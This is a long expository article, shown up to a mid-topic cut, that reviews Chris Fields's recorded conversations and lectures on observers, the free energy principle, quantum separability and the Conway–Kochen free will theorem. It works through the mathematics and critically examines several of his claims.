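# Chris Fields on observers, agency and artificial minds in podcasts, livestreams and recorded conversations

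## Who Chris Fields is, where he has spoken, and the free energy principle

Chris Fields is a physicist and former molecular biologist who works on what it takes for a physical system to observe, to act and to have a mind. He has written scientific papers on these questions and discussed them at length in podcasts, online lectures and video meetings, many of them with the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University. He often starts from the free energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that any system that persists behaves as if it were reducing its uncertainty about its surroundings. Fields and several co-authors have restated the principle in quantum theory, and one of the unusual conclusions he draws from this is that an observer need not be alive.

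In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion*, his first recorded meeting with the neuroscientist and psychoanalyst Mark Solms, Fields described himself as a lapsed physicist, philosopher and molecular biologist. He said he trained in physics, took his degree in philosophy, worked on the Human Genome Project (the effort to read the whole of human DNA), and then spent a long time in and out of the private sector, doing no science. A book by the neurologist Antonio Damasio helped bring him back to science. He was interested in observers before any of these careers. In high school he got hold of a preprint by the physicist John Wheeler containing a drawing of the universe looking at itself, and he told Solms that it affected him deeply, though the effect took a very long time to show.

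The show notes for *Chris Fields*, an interview on Tevin Naidu's Mind-Body Solution podcast, outline Fields's career. He began in experimental physics and received a doctorate in the philosophy of science from the University of Colorado, Boulder, in 1985. He was an early developer of software for analysing DNA sequences automatically, the first scientific director of the National Center for Genome Resources in Santa Fe, and the first chief scientific officer of the company Molecular Informatics. He has published more than 150 refereed papers in areas including nuclear physics, artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, and he holds a 1994 US patent on a chip that simulates a neuron of the mammalian cortex. The notes describe him as an independent scientist, while *The Physics of Free Will*, a written interview, gives his affiliation as the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts.

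### The recordings

The earliest recording in the table below is Theories of Everything's *Michael Levin Λ Karl Friston Λ Chris Fields*, a podcast conversation of nearly two hours hosted by Curt Jaimungal. The Levin Lab's *Presentations* and Tufts University both date it to 30 June 2022. Most of the others come from Levin's podcast and YouTube channel, Thoughtforms Life. The Levin Lab's *Conversations and Guests* gives dates for many of them, but Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with Mark Solms and Chris Fields #4* has no date.

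In 2023 Fields also taught an online course for the Active Inference Institute, an organisation devoted to Friston's ideas. The syllabus, Active Inference Institute's *Physics as Information Processing* (2023), lists six monthly lectures, each followed by a discussion session.

The dates given for the two 2026 appearances are podcast release dates. Thoughtforms Life (2026) released *Discussion #1 at the Platonic Space Symposium* in January. In April, Thoughtforms Life (2026) released a talk by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborator Chetan Prakash, which Fields joined for the discussion.

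| Date | With | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Friston, Levin | Podcast, Theories of Everything | Consciousness, cognition, the emergence of a self |
| Probably January 2023 | Solms, Levin | Meeting, Thoughtforms Life | Observers in physics, engineered sentience |
| Probably January 2023, and 10 March 2023 | Douglas Brash, Levin | Two meetings | Cancer, multicellularity and cognition |
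| 22 March 2023 | Solms, Levin | Meeting | Theories of consciousness, cognitive control |
| 4 May 2023 | Solms, Levin | Meeting | Active inference, qualia, brains, bacteria |
| 11 May 2023 | Richard Watson, Levin | Meeting | Error-correcting codes, reductionism |
| May to October 2023 | Ander Aguirre (discussion sessions) | Online course, Active Inference Institute | Physics as information processing |
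| 3 June 2024 | Joscha Bach, Levin | Meeting | Computation, physics, AI, consciousness |
| Undated, after the Bach meeting | An interviewer named Gunnar | Text, *The Physics of Free Will* | Information, observers, free will |
| Undated | Tevin Naidu | Podcast, Mind-Body Solution | What a theory of consciousness is for |
| Undated | Solms, Levin | Meeting, Thoughtforms Life | Novel behaviour, explanted brain tissue, sleep |
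| Undated | Tim Jackson, Friston, Levin | Meeting | The free energy principle, philosophy, evolution |
| Undated | Watson, Levin | Meeting | Error correction, observers, paradox |
| Undated | Solms, Friston, Thomas Pollak, Levin | Meeting | Introspection in natural and synthetic agents |
| Undated | Aaron Sloman, Anthony Leggett, Levin | Meeting | General discussion |
| 21 January 2026 | Levin, Friston and others | Symposium discussion, Thoughtforms Life | Mathematics, identity, attractors |
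| 11 April 2026 | Hoffman, Prakash, Robert Chis-Ciure, Levin | Talk and discussion, Thoughtforms Life | Collective intelligence |

The Levin Lab lists the first Solms meeting under 27 January 2022, but that date is wrong. In the conversation, Solms mentions a flurry of media talk about sentient machines "since this Lambda thing". "Lambda" is evidently the transcription software's spelling of LaMDA, the Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers publicly called sentient in June 2022, so the meeting took place after that. The lab's list is in reverse chronological order, and the entry just above the Solms meeting is dated 27 January 2023, so the listed year is most likely off by one.

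Psybertron's *Chris Fields et al*, a blog post written soon after the blogger heard the Solms conversation, also points to 2023. It mentions a talk by Solms from "exactly a year ago", which Active Inference Institute's *ActInf GuestStream 16 Mark Solms* (2022) dates to 2022. The first Brash meeting has the same suspect date and sits in the same part of the list, so it probably belongs to January 2023 as well. Levin's dates call for some caution in any case, because his page gives both 27 March and 11 May 2024 for what looks like a single conversation with Hoffman.

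Nearly all of this is unscripted talk among people who like each other's work. Levin calls one of the Solms sessions a "working meeting and discussion", and Psybertron's *Chris Fields talks with Mark Solms* calls the first a "very informal chat". In that chat Fields says that one of Solms's papers had him saying yes every couple of paragraphs, and Solms replies that "intuitively one feels everything you've said must be true". Levin and Friston, who also talk with Fields in the recordings, are his co-authors. The recordings are therefore good evidence of how Fields explains himself to people who already share much of his outlook, but weaker evidence of how his arguments fare against someone who doesn't.

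The transcripts on Levin's site also contain wording errors, because software produced them. In the first Solms meeting, the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Lee Smolin appear as "Carla Ravelli" and "Lise Molin". Those errors are harmless, but a lost negation is more serious. The transcript has Fields saying that most physicists "are particularly interested in consciousness", but the same sentence goes on to describe their wish to get away from the idea that physics involves observers, so he must have said "aren't" or something like it.

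Fields also misspeaks. Lifeboat Foundation's *Levin Λ Friston Λ Fields* (2025) reproduces a correction he emailed to Jaimungal, explaining that he had named the philosopher Peter Strawson when he meant Strawson's son Galen. Galen has worked on panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of matter. The written interview and the course are safer sources for exact wording, since the institute's journal curates the course transcripts.

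### The free energy principle

Friston first proposed the principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to systems of every size. A bacterium swimming in search of food is a convenient example because biologists know its machinery well. *Escherichia coli* has surface receptors that bind sugars and amino acids, motors that spin the filaments it swims with, and an internal chemistry that connects the two. While the receptors bind more and more food molecules, the cell mostly keeps going straight. When binding falls, it soon tumbles and heads in a random new direction. The cell moves toward the food by repeating this often enough.

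The first idea needed is the *Markov blanket*, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced into statistics. It means the set of states separating a system from its environment, such that the two sides are statistically independent once the blanket's states are known. For the bacterium, the blanket consists of sensory states (the receptors) and active states (the motors). The chemistry inside is on one side of it and the food in the water on the other. In symbols, with *b* for the state of the blanket:

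p(inside, outside | *b*) = p(inside | *b*) × p(outside | *b*)

Someone who already knows exactly what the receptors and motors are doing learns nothing more about the cell's interior by measuring the sugar outside. The bacterium and the water still affect each other all the time, but only through the blanket. A real cell doesn't fit this definition perfectly, because heat and some small molecules cross the membrane without touching a receptor, so a modeller has to decide which leaks to ignore.

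Because the bacterium has a blanket, its internal states have no direct contact with the sugar outside. In *The Physics of Free Will*, Fields says that a system sees only "a play of bits on my boundary" and needs a theory of what lies behind them. That theory is the *generative model*, the expectations about the environment that the system's internal states can be read as encoding. The bacterium doesn't literally expect anything, but its receptors adapt chemically to the level of food they have recently encountered, so the state of the receptor machinery works like a running expectation. The cell changes course when the current level falls below it.

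*Surprise* here is a number that measures how badly a sensory input fits the model. If the model gives the input *s* a probability p(*s*), the surprise is −ln p(*s*), which is zero for an input that was certain and larger the less probable the input was. A system that kept its surprise low would mostly receive the kinds of input it expects. But surprise is hard to calculate, because finding p(*s*) means adding up the probabilities of every possible way the world could have produced *s*, and outside toy examples there are far too many.

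*Variational free energy* gets around this. It is a computable upper bound on surprise. Let *x* stand for the hidden state of the world and q(*x*) for the system's current guess about it. Then

F = −ln p(*s*) + D[q(*x*) ‖ p(*x* | *s*)]

The first term is the surprise. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current guess is from the best guess the model allows given the input. It is zero when the two coincide and is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. F also equals the average of ln q(*x*) − ln p(*s*, *x*) over the guess q. This expression no longer contains the troublesome p(*s*), only the guess and the generative model, which are both on the system's side of the blanket.

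Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bacterium's model gives a probability of 0.8 to being in a food-rich patch and 0.2 to being in a poor one. Its receptors are occupied nine times out of ten in a rich patch and one time out of ten in a poor one. The receptors are now empty, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 under the model, so the surprise is about 1.35. If the internal guess is still 80 per cent for "rich", the divergence adds about 0.52 and F is about 1.86. Revising the guess to 31 per cent, the correct figure given empty receptors, reduces the divergence to zero and F to 1.35.

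F now equals the surprise, so the bacterium can't lower it by revising its guess further and has to move. If it swims until its receptors are occupied, an input with a probability of 0.74 under the model, the surprise falls to 0.30, and F falls to the same value once the bacterium updates its guess.

*Active inference* describes perception and action as these two ways of reducing variational free energy. Perception changes the guess to fit the input, and action changes the input to fit the model. Lowering F limits surprise because surprise can't exceed F. When F is 0.30, for example, surprise is at most 0.30. But F can fall while surprise stays the same, as happened when the bacterium only revised its guess.

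The model in the example gives 0.8 to a rich patch, even though most of the water is poor, because the figure describes where bacteria of this kind are typically found while they remain alive. It is only a weak guide to how common food is. An expectation of this sort plays the role that a desire plays in everyday explanations of behaviour. It also connects surprise with survival. A living bacterium keeps to a small range of the temperatures, salt levels and food supplies it might encounter. This range is an attractor, a set of states toward which a system tends to move and near which it stays. At the Platonic Space symposium, a speaker whom the transcript calls "Carl", evidently Friston, identified an organism's stress with its "self-information", another name for surprise. He explained it as the implausibility of finding that kind of thing away from its attracting set.

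The argument so far supports saying that the bacterium's chemistry behaves as if it were reducing F. A biologist can describe it that way or refer only to receptors and motors. Gunnar's summary of the principle in *The Physics of Free Will* makes the stronger claim that every thing that exists, person or particle, is "a kind of cognitive agent". The formula alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't specify when a system that can be described as holding expectations really holds them.

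The formula also doesn't determine which systems have a suitable blanket. Friston's group works on that question in classical statistical physics, while Fields uses quantum theory. He answers in the syllabus for the Active Inference Institute course that the principle applies to "everything measurable".

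## What Fields counts as an observer

In *The Physics of Free Will*, Fields defines an observer as any physical system that interacts with an environment, and observation as the exchange of information between them. When Gunnar asked whether every physical system is then an observer, Fields agreed, provided that the system is *separable* from its environment, which in quantum theory means that the two are not entangled.

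Suppose that a universe U consists of two parts, A and B. Quantum theory assigns U a joint state, written |AB⟩. If this equals a state of A times a state of B, so that |AB⟩ = |A⟩|B⟩, the parts are separable and each has a state of its own. If it doesn't factor in this way, they are entangled, and no complete description of A leaves B out. A bacterium is therefore an observer if the joint state of the cell and the water factors into one state for each. A grain of sand could qualify on the same terms. (Whether either of them chooses or feels anything is a separate matter.)

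Fields treats separability and the Markov blanket as one condition in two languages, but they are only close, not identical. A blanket provides only conditional independence, so the cell's chemistry can still vary with the sugar outside. In a factored state like |A⟩|B⟩, A and B aren't correlated at all. The match is better for mixed states, which physicists use when they don't know exactly which quantum state a system is in. A mixed state is separable if it is a mixture of factored states. A and B may then vary together, but they are independent for anyone who knows which of those factored states the system is actually in.

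### Separability in place of the blanket

In *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2022), Fields, Friston and colleagues rebuilt the principle on this condition. Daniel Friedman, the host of the Active Inference Institute course, asked what had made this step possible, and Fields pointed to an analogy between the Markov blanket and the *holographic screen*. The screen, an idea from black hole physics, is a boundary that holds a finite number of bits, and those bits are all that anyone outside can learn about what lies behind it. Both the blanket and the screen limit the information that one system can have about another. Friedman replied that the institute had discussed this at length in its livestream 40.

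The construction starts with the energy of the isolated universe U, which Fields and colleagues divide into the internal energy of A, the internal energy of B and the energy of their interaction, H_AB. If the interaction is weak compared with what goes on inside each part, and the period of interest is short, then A and B are approximately separable. In that case the interaction takes the form

H_AB = β k_B T × (α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_N M_N)

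Each M is a yes/no question with the answer +1 or −1, and the α's are weights that add up to 1. T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and β is at least ln 2, which ensures that every answer requires at least a minimum amount of energy. These N questions are asked at the boundary between A and B, which Fields pictures as a row of N *qubits*. A qubit is the simplest quantum system that can answer a yes/no question. A and B take turns setting the qubits for the other to read, and neither can learn more than N bits about the other in one cycle.

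Nothing in this picture has a position in space. Friston's version assumed that things already exist in space and time and that randomness is the same for every observer. The quantum version drops both assumptions. Fields's fifth lecture treats spacetime itself as something observers construct from the information they exchange.

The word "approximately" matters here because an observer has to interact with its environment to observe anything, and interaction entangles the two. Left alone for long enough, the joint system drifts toward maximum entanglement, and the observer and environment are no longer distinct. Fields accepts this. In his third lecture he said that the free energy principle pushes systems toward entanglement, because A predicts B best when the two are doing exactly the same thing. He then asked why people aren't all entangled with their surroundings. He answered that complicated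 systems need many internal states, which keep them distinct, and that they give off waste heat, which makes their surroundings harder to predict.

This answer probably doesn't go far enough. A warm cell in water constantly exchanges heat with its surroundings, and on the standard account such contact entangles the two in a tiny fraction of a second. Taken strictly, the definition might then exclude the bacterium it is supposed to cover. It works better if "separable" applies only to a few large-scale variables, such as how many receptors are occupied, and not to the motion of individual molecules, but then somebody has to choose those variables.

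Fields also distinguishes observers in general from the kind he finds interesting. In the third lecture, the smallest "interesting observer" needs a way of looking at part of its boundary, a memory to compare what it sees now with what it saw before, and a clock to mark the memory as past. It also needs a supply of energy, and it can't use the part of the boundary that supplies energy for looking. Since energy is limited, the system has to divide it between looking and remembering. Fields says the universal solution is to remember things in less detail than they were seen.

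An observer also needs a standard of comparison. Fields calls such a standard a *quantum reference frame*, because a ruler or a clock is a physical object that obeys quantum theory. A bacterium's standard includes its running expectation of food, which a molecule inside the cell encodes. Quantum theory forbids exact copies of an unknown state, so an observer who wants someone else to use exactly the same standard has to send the object itself, not just a description of it.

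Two observers whose standards differ will misread each other. Suppose Bob sets a qubit to "up" by his standard and Alice measures it by hers. If the standards are at right angles, she gets "up" half the time. Fields told the class that at 45 degrees she gets it 75 per cent of the time, but the usual rule for a spin, cos²(θ/2), gives about 85 per cent. The slip doesn't affect his argument that uncertain results come from a mismatch between the two parties' standards.

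### What an answer costs

Fields traces the connection between information and energy to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann in the 1870s. Someone who measures the temperature and pressure of a gas can't tell which of an enormous number of arrangements its atoms are in. Boltzmann defined entropy by counting these arrangements:

S = k_B ln W

W is the number of states that look the same from outside. A yes/no answer that halves W lowers the entropy by k_B ln 2. Multiplying this by the temperature gives an energy, k_B T ln 2, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The physicist Rolf Landauer arrived at the same quantity in the 1960s, and Fields says one line of algebra leads from Boltzmann's formula to Landauer's.

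The algebra is right, but Landauer's principle is about erasing a bit, which means resetting a memory regardless of what it held. Fields calls this equivalent to resolving one's uncertainty irreversibly. In principle, an observer with a blank memory can take a reading with less energy than Landauer's minimum, and needs to spend that minimum only when it clears the memory for reuse. Fields and colleagues avoid this difficulty by applying the minimum to receiving a bit and irreversibly recording it on a boundary that both sides overwrite in every cycle.

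Using energy also takes time, and energy multiplied by time is what physicists call action. Planck's constant has the same units, and Fields concludes that it is the least action needed to get one yes/no answer. The interview and the 2022 paper use the reduced constant, ħ, while the second lecture uses h, which is larger by a factor of 2π.

In a theorem published in 1998, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least a time of h/4E to change into a state that a measurement could perfectly distinguish from the original. Energy times time is therefore at least h/4, or about 1.57ħ. By this bound, Fields's minimum is too low if he means ħ, and four times too high if he means h.

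The discrepancy appears in the paper's own numbers. Fields and colleagues put the minimum time for recording a bit at ħ/(k_B T ln 2), roughly 30 femtoseconds at body temperature (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). They also give a limit of roughly 50 femtoseconds, which they attribute to the uncertainty relation between time and energy. The second limit is exactly the Margolus–Levitin time for an energy of k_B T ln 2, so a system with only that much energy couldn't record a bit in 30 femtoseconds. A system with more energy could, because the Margolus–Levitin theorem concerns the energy a system has, whereas Landauer's principle concerns the energy it gives up as heat. Fields is right that a physical answer takes finite energy and time, and that Planck's constant sets the scale, but one bit doesn't correspond exactly to one unit of action.

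His biological example is weaker. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive molecule in the retina, changes shape in about 200 femtoseconds. In the second lecture Fields multiplied this time by Landauer's minimum energy, got 6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and noted how close it was to h, which is 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴. He inferred that rhodopsin is nearly optimal, though he granted that it can't be quite as efficient as he was assuming. But he had only assumed that rhodopsin uses the minimum energy. A photon triggers the change, and a photon of the blue-green light that rhodopsin absorbs best carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, more than a hundred times as much. Multiplying the time by that energy gives about 120h.

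### Entanglement depends on the description

Fields says that separability isn't a plain fact about a system, which matters if separability makes something an observer. He credits a 2001 paper by the physicist Paolo Zanardi with showing that whether a system is entangled depends on how one describes it, and concludes that entanglement is "not ontological, it's observer-relative".

Two qubits are enough to see how this can happen. Call them a and b, and put them in the state

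(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Measuring a and b gives either 0 for both or 1 for both, with equal probability. No state of a multiplied by a state of b gives this result, so the two are entangled. By the standard measure, they share one bit of entanglement.

Now describe the same pair by different properties. Keep a, but replace b with c = a XOR b, which is 0 when a and b agree and 1 when they differ. In |00⟩ the bits agree, so a = 0 and c = 0. In |11⟩ they agree again, so a = 1 and c = 0. Written in terms of a and c, the state is

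(|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 = [(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2] × |0⟩

The state factors, even though nobody has touched the qubits. The property c is definitely 0, a is an equal combination of 0 and 1, and the two are not entangled.

The mathematics is beyond dispute, but "observer-relative" can suggest that experimenters have more freedom than they do. Suppose a is in Vienna and b is in Boston. Someone in Boston can measure b, but c is a property of the pair, and nobody in Boston can measure it without some connection to Vienna. Once the experimenters have settled which measurements each can make, they will all agree that a and b are entangled. So entanglement is relative to how the system is divided, and physical circumstances often determine the division.

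The same relativity applies to observers. Whether a bacterium is separable from the water depends on where one draws the boundary and which variables one uses. Fields told Gunnar that this is true of systems in general.

An observer can't settle the question about itself either. In the fourth lecture, Fields said that Alice, making a single kind of measurement, can't measure the entanglement across her own boundary, so she can't know that she has a state of her own. Detecting entanglement takes two parties who measure separately and then compare their results, as physicists do in tests of Bell's inequality, a limit on how strongly the results could agree without entanglement. To compare results, the two need a common language, including a common meaning for "up". But in Fields's theory, parties who fully share a reference frame are entangled and no longer count as two. He called it a "fine-tuning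 assumption" that observers can share enough to talk and still remain separate, and he offered the problem to the class as a research project.

### How an observer identifies an object

Before observers can compare notes about a thing, they have to be able to find it. The biologist Douglas Brash, who studies how sunlight causes skin cancer, raised this in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Douglas Brash, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*. Brash divides the properties of a thing into those that must stay the same for it to remain that thing and those that are free to change. An apple with a drop of water on it is still the same apple. (His daughter's dog, which barks at him when he puts on a hat, seems to draw the line elsewhere.)

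Fields said that he makes the same distinction in his own work, between what he calls *reference* and *pointer* properties. The name "pointer" comes from the needle of an old voltmeter, which moves to show the reading, while the casing and its place on the bench stay fixed and let the physicist find the instrument. He connected this distinction with superposition, the quantum combination of alternatives such as "here" and "there". If he identifies his laptop by its position on the desk, the laptop can't be in a superposition of positions, or he would never identify it. Superpositions can therefore show up only in pointer properties, "by definition", he said.

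Fields blames the neglect of reference properties for much of the measurement problem, the puzzle of why a measurement has one definite result when the equations of quantum theory seem to give a combination of several. His example was a diagram that the physicist Max Tegmark used in two well-known papers. It divides the universe into the part of the observer's mind that registers the pointer, the pointer itself, and everything else. The voltmeter's casing falls under "everything else", and nobody has to explain how the observer found it. Fields said engineers discuss such things daily, but he called his view a "minority position" among physicists.

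The point about identification is sound, but it does little to solve the measurement problem. That problem is about the voltmeter's needle, which Fields himself counts as a pointer property. He could also identify his laptop by its serial number. Its position would then be a pointer property and free to be in a superposition, yet nobody has ever seen a laptop in two places. Identification doesn't explain why, and most physicists would cite the laptop's constant contact with air and light.

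Later in the conversation Brash and Levin wondered whether brains contain representations at all, and Fields said that the word is ambiguous because it doesn't specify "representation for whom". The visual system contains and uses maps of the retina. The part of the brain that tells a person what they are thinking has no access to those maps. It makes up a story in words, which the lower-level processes don't use. So a representation may exist for one part of a brain, or for a neuroscientist studying it, but not for the person.

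### Whether observers are in the world or in the model

The same question applies to the expectations that the free energy principle attributes to a bacterium. The bacterium itself might have them, or they might exist only for the biologist who models it. Mel Andrews, a critic of the principle, raises this issue in "The Math is Not the Territory", treating the principle as a mathematical structure that scientists can interpret in various ways, so that the mathematics alone is neither true nor false of any actual cell. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar objection to Markov blankets. In Pearl's work, a blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and treating it as a physical boundary that an organism maintains requires a further argument.

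Tim Jackson, a biologist who works on venoms and other toxins, brought up Andrews's paper in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Tim Jackson, Karl Friston, and Chris Fields*. He wanted to read the principle as telling us something about reality without falling into what he called literalism, the mistake of assuming that a description matches the thing itself one to one. He also insisted that "there are good maps and bad maps", and that if the principle is a good one, somebody should be able to say what it gets right.

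Friston answered that, under the principle, a modeller who assumes that the gap between variational free energy and surprise is small can say only that "it looks as if this system is making inferences". One could close the gap by defining the system's generative model as the exact description of the states the system tends to occupy. Friston thought this was a nice philosophical move but had no practical use, because nobody would ever know what that model was.

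Fields took a harder line. He worried that the free energy principle would, like quantum theory, produce a discipline of interpretation that "goes on for decades and achieves nothing". He said literalism is "forbidden by the physics", which rules out constructing a model of that kind even in principle. Jackson agreed and added that evolution leads to the same conclusion, since the territory keeps changing.

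The reply succeeds against literalism as Jackson defined it, because an observer that gets at most N bits per cycle through its boundary can't build a perfect copy of what lies on the other side. But Andrews and Bruineberg's objection doesn't depend on anyone claiming a perfect copy. A model that leaves out nearly everything can still be wrong about what it includes, as a road map can be wrong about whether there is a bridge. They ask which features of the model belong to the bacterium and which to the biologist, and a limit on how much anyone can know doesn't settle that.

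Friston's "as if" comes closer, mainly because it drops the disputed claim. Fields can't easily do the same. He told Gunnar that the informational view "really is a statement about what our universe is like", but in his second lecture he said that quantum theory "tells us nothing about ontology", or what exists. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless being an observer is something like having a velocity. A car has a velocity only relative to something else, but once someone picks that reference, the velocity is a matter of fact. Likewise, once someone has fixed a boundary and a set of measurements, whether the joint state factors is a matter of fact.

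That would be a reasonable answer to Bruineberg about boundaries, but it doesn't help with expectations, because a joint state can factor whether or not anything inside the system counts as an expectation. Fields's question to Brash is more useful here. The bacterium's running record of recent food changes what its motors do, so the record is, in a straightforward sense, for the bacterium. A grain of sand can be just as separable from the beach without having any such record.

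## What Fields counts as an agent, and whether particles have free will

Fields credits particles with free will as well as observation. "If anything has free will, everything does," he told Gunnar in *The Physics of Free Will*, summing up a theorem by the Princeton mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen. He said that their second paper removes the condition and concludes that everything has free will under any physically reasonable notion of observation. Conway and Kochen are more cautious than this in both papers, and they use "free" in a much weaker sense than most people do.

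### The free will theorem

Conway and Kochen (2006), in *The Free Will Theorem*, describe two experimenters, A on Earth and B on Mars, who each have one of a pair of particles. The particles have spin 1, where spin is a built-in angular momentum that comes in fixed amounts. An experimenter can pick a direction and measure the square of the spin along it, which always gives 0 or 1. The theorem rests on three physical premises:

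- SPIN: measuring along three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- TWIN: experimenters can prepare two particles so that, whenever A and B measure along the same direction, they get the same result.
- FIN: information can't travel faster than some finite speed, in practice the speed of light.

Quantum theory predicts SPIN and TWIN, and relativity supports FIN. Conway and Kochen also assume that the past doesn't fix the experimenters' choices. A picks one of 40 sets of three perpendicular directions, and B picks one of 33 single directions.

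Suppose the past does fix how B's particle will respond. Then some function θ(*w*) gives 0 or 1 for each direction *w* that B might pick. It can't depend on A's choice, because no signal about that choice has reached Mars. By TWIN, A's results along three directions *x*, *y* and *z* must be θ(*x*), θ(*y*) and θ(*z*), and by SPIN exactly one of them is 0. So θ must assign 0s and 1s to the 33 directions without breaking SPIN. Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that this is impossible for a set of 117 directions, and Asher Peres later found the set of 33. No such θ exists, so the past doesn't fix the particle's response.

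That is all "free" means here. It doesn't involve wanting anything or weighing up alternatives.

The proof depends on the experimenters' freedom. If the past had already settled that B would measure along the seventh direction, the particle would need a result only for that direction. The other 32 values of θ would not be needed, so there would be no contradiction.

### Whether the second paper drops the "if"

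Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, replace FIN with a premise they call MIN. It requires that B can freely choose any of the 33 directions without affecting the response of A's particle, and likewise for A's choice and B's particle. They state that SPIN, TWIN and MIN imply that the particle's response is free. The theorem doesn't list the experimenters' free choice as a separate condition because MIN already includes it. Their introduction states the condition directly: "if indeed we humans have free will". They add that having a computer program make the choice wouldn't remove this condition, since somebody has to choose the program.

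Fields therefore misreads the second paper, and he has repeated the mistake in print. In *Life, its origin, and its distribution* (2025), Fields and Levin write that the later version replaces the "if – then" of the original with something stronger. Kochen disagrees. His *Born's Rule, EPR, and the Free Will Theorem* (2017) still makes the result depend on free experimenters, and in *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) he says that "the original theorem was conditional". Fields also remembers the 2006 paper ending with the question of whether this applies to electrons, and the answer "Yes". It actually ends with Einstein and dice, though Conway and Kochen say earlier that a variant of the proof would make spin-1/2 particles, which include electrons, "just as much free agents".

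Kochen's 2022 paper would suit Fields better because its "absolute" theorem has no free experimenter. A computer goes through the 40 sets of directions in a fixed order and displays what θ predicts for each. Without making any choices, B stops at the first prediction that breaks the SPIN rule, makes that measurement, and gets a result that contradicts θ. But the proof still assumes that a single θ covers all 33 directions while the rest of the particle's past stays the same, which seems to be the assumption that the experimenter's free choice was there to justify. A strict determinist can reject it by arguing that B could have measured along another direction only if the past had been different too.

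The step from these particles to "everything" is also Fields's own. The theorem covers one kind of measurement on specially prepared pairs.

### Chance, freedom and agency

In *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009) argue that the theorem proves less than Conway and Kochen believe. For theories in which the past fixes every result, physicists already had the conclusion from John Bell's 1964 work, and several authors had derived it from the experiment Conway and Kochen use. Goldstein and colleagues say the conclusion is false for theories with built-in chance.

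Conway and Kochen had claimed that chance makes no difference, because one could draw all the random numbers in advance and count them as part of the past. Goldstein and colleagues give a counterexample, using the probabilities that quantum theory assigns to the experiment. A gets each of the three possible results a third of the time whatever B chooses, and B gets 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 one-third of the time whatever A chooses. When their directions match, their results agree. So SPIN and TWIN hold, and so does MIN if it means that neither choice affects the other side's probabilities. Drawing the numbers in advance violates MIN, because each of the 40 × 33 = 1,320 pairs of choices has its own random list, and which list applies depends on both choices at once.

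By their account, Kochen replied that MIN should protect the actual result and not just its probability. They couldn't see what this would mean in a theory where the result is a matter of chance.

The dispute affects Fields because Conway and Kochen called particles "free" rather than merely "random" on the grounds that free behaviour can be twinned and random behaviour can't. The counterexample is both random and twinned, so it leaves particles with an unusual, correlated kind of chance, which isn't agency. On the usual reading of quantum theory, nothing in a uranium atom's past determines when it decays, yet no one thinks the atom decides when to decay. A bacterium also tumbles in nearly random directions, but its receptors control *when* it tumbles, and without that control it would only wander.

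Fields and Levin anticipate the objection. They grant that one can attribute the theorem's result to randomness, but say that even this gives a system "a degree of autonomy", which evolution or engineering can scale up. The bacterium shows how evolution can use randomness, but evolution also had to add a link between food and tumbling, which randomness alone can't supply.

They also describe a different kind of freedom. Two systems that aren't entangled process their inputs independently, so each is free of the other in how it interprets them. Their pasts may still determine what they do, just as two wind-up clocks in different houses run independently but are both fully determined.

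Fields and Levin then define an agent as any system that complies with both the Conway–Kochen theorem and the free energy principle. The theorem's own particles don't fit this definition well. They are entangled twins, so neither is separable from its surroundings, which include the other. At best, the pair is a single agent. Conway and Kochen come close to saying this when they write that the two particles jointly make a free decision.

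### Goals as attractors

The free energy principle is supposed to supply the goals. In a discussion session of the Active Inference Institute course, the anthropologist Ana Hurtado asked whether a process with a direction in time needs a goal. Fields answered that one could state the whole principle by saying that every system has a goal, which is to minimise prediction error, or to respond to its environment in a way that preserves its own identity. Friston was more guarded when he spoke with Jackson on Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He said that the principle itself "doesn't appeal to any teleology", meaning purpose, and that talk of purpose helps give people intuitions.

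Brash pressed the point in his meeting with Fields and Levin, also on Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He said a thermostat stores a set point, measures the current temperature and compares the two, whereas an attractor, as he understood it, is more like a gravitational hole that things fall into. Fields said he didn't see the distinction, since "you can view the attractor as a representation of a goal state". In his account, anything moving in the landscape around the attractor measures locally whether it is going up or down, and that determines what it does next.

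Brash wasn't fully persuaded. He said later that a goal seems to need an internal representation and an attractor doesn't. A marble in a bowl illustrates his point. It settles at the bottom without measuring anything, and the only way to change its "goal" is to reshape the bowl. To change a thermostat's goal, you can turn the dial and leave everything else alone. This suggests a usable test, which is whether changing something inside the system can make it head somewhere else. Some living tissue may pass this test. Levin told Brash that his lab keeps a line of two-headed flatworms that no genetic change produced, so something other than the genes appears to store the shape that the worms regrow.

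Levin preferred a continuum from two magnets to Romeo and Juliet. A magnet stays pressed against a barrier, while the lovers find a way round it, even if that means moving apart for a time. Fields connected this with the landscape around a real attractor, which he said is bumpy, and a competent system has to get out of the shallow dips on the way. An organism also changes the landscape as it moves, and may even shift the attractor. People change their social environment just by talking, whereas somebody crossing a desert doesn't move the mountains.

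This account of agency is better than the one the free will theorem provides, because it distinguishes an organism from a marble, which never alters its bowl. But it also undercuts the claim that an attractor by itself amounts to a goal, since the organism differs from the marble in everything it can do besides move toward an attractor.

### The environment as an agent

In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation #1 between Chris Fields, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, Fields said that the environment is also an agent, with "its own agenda". Levin called the idea critical because biologists usually assume that the environment has no agency, apart from a few parasites and competitors.

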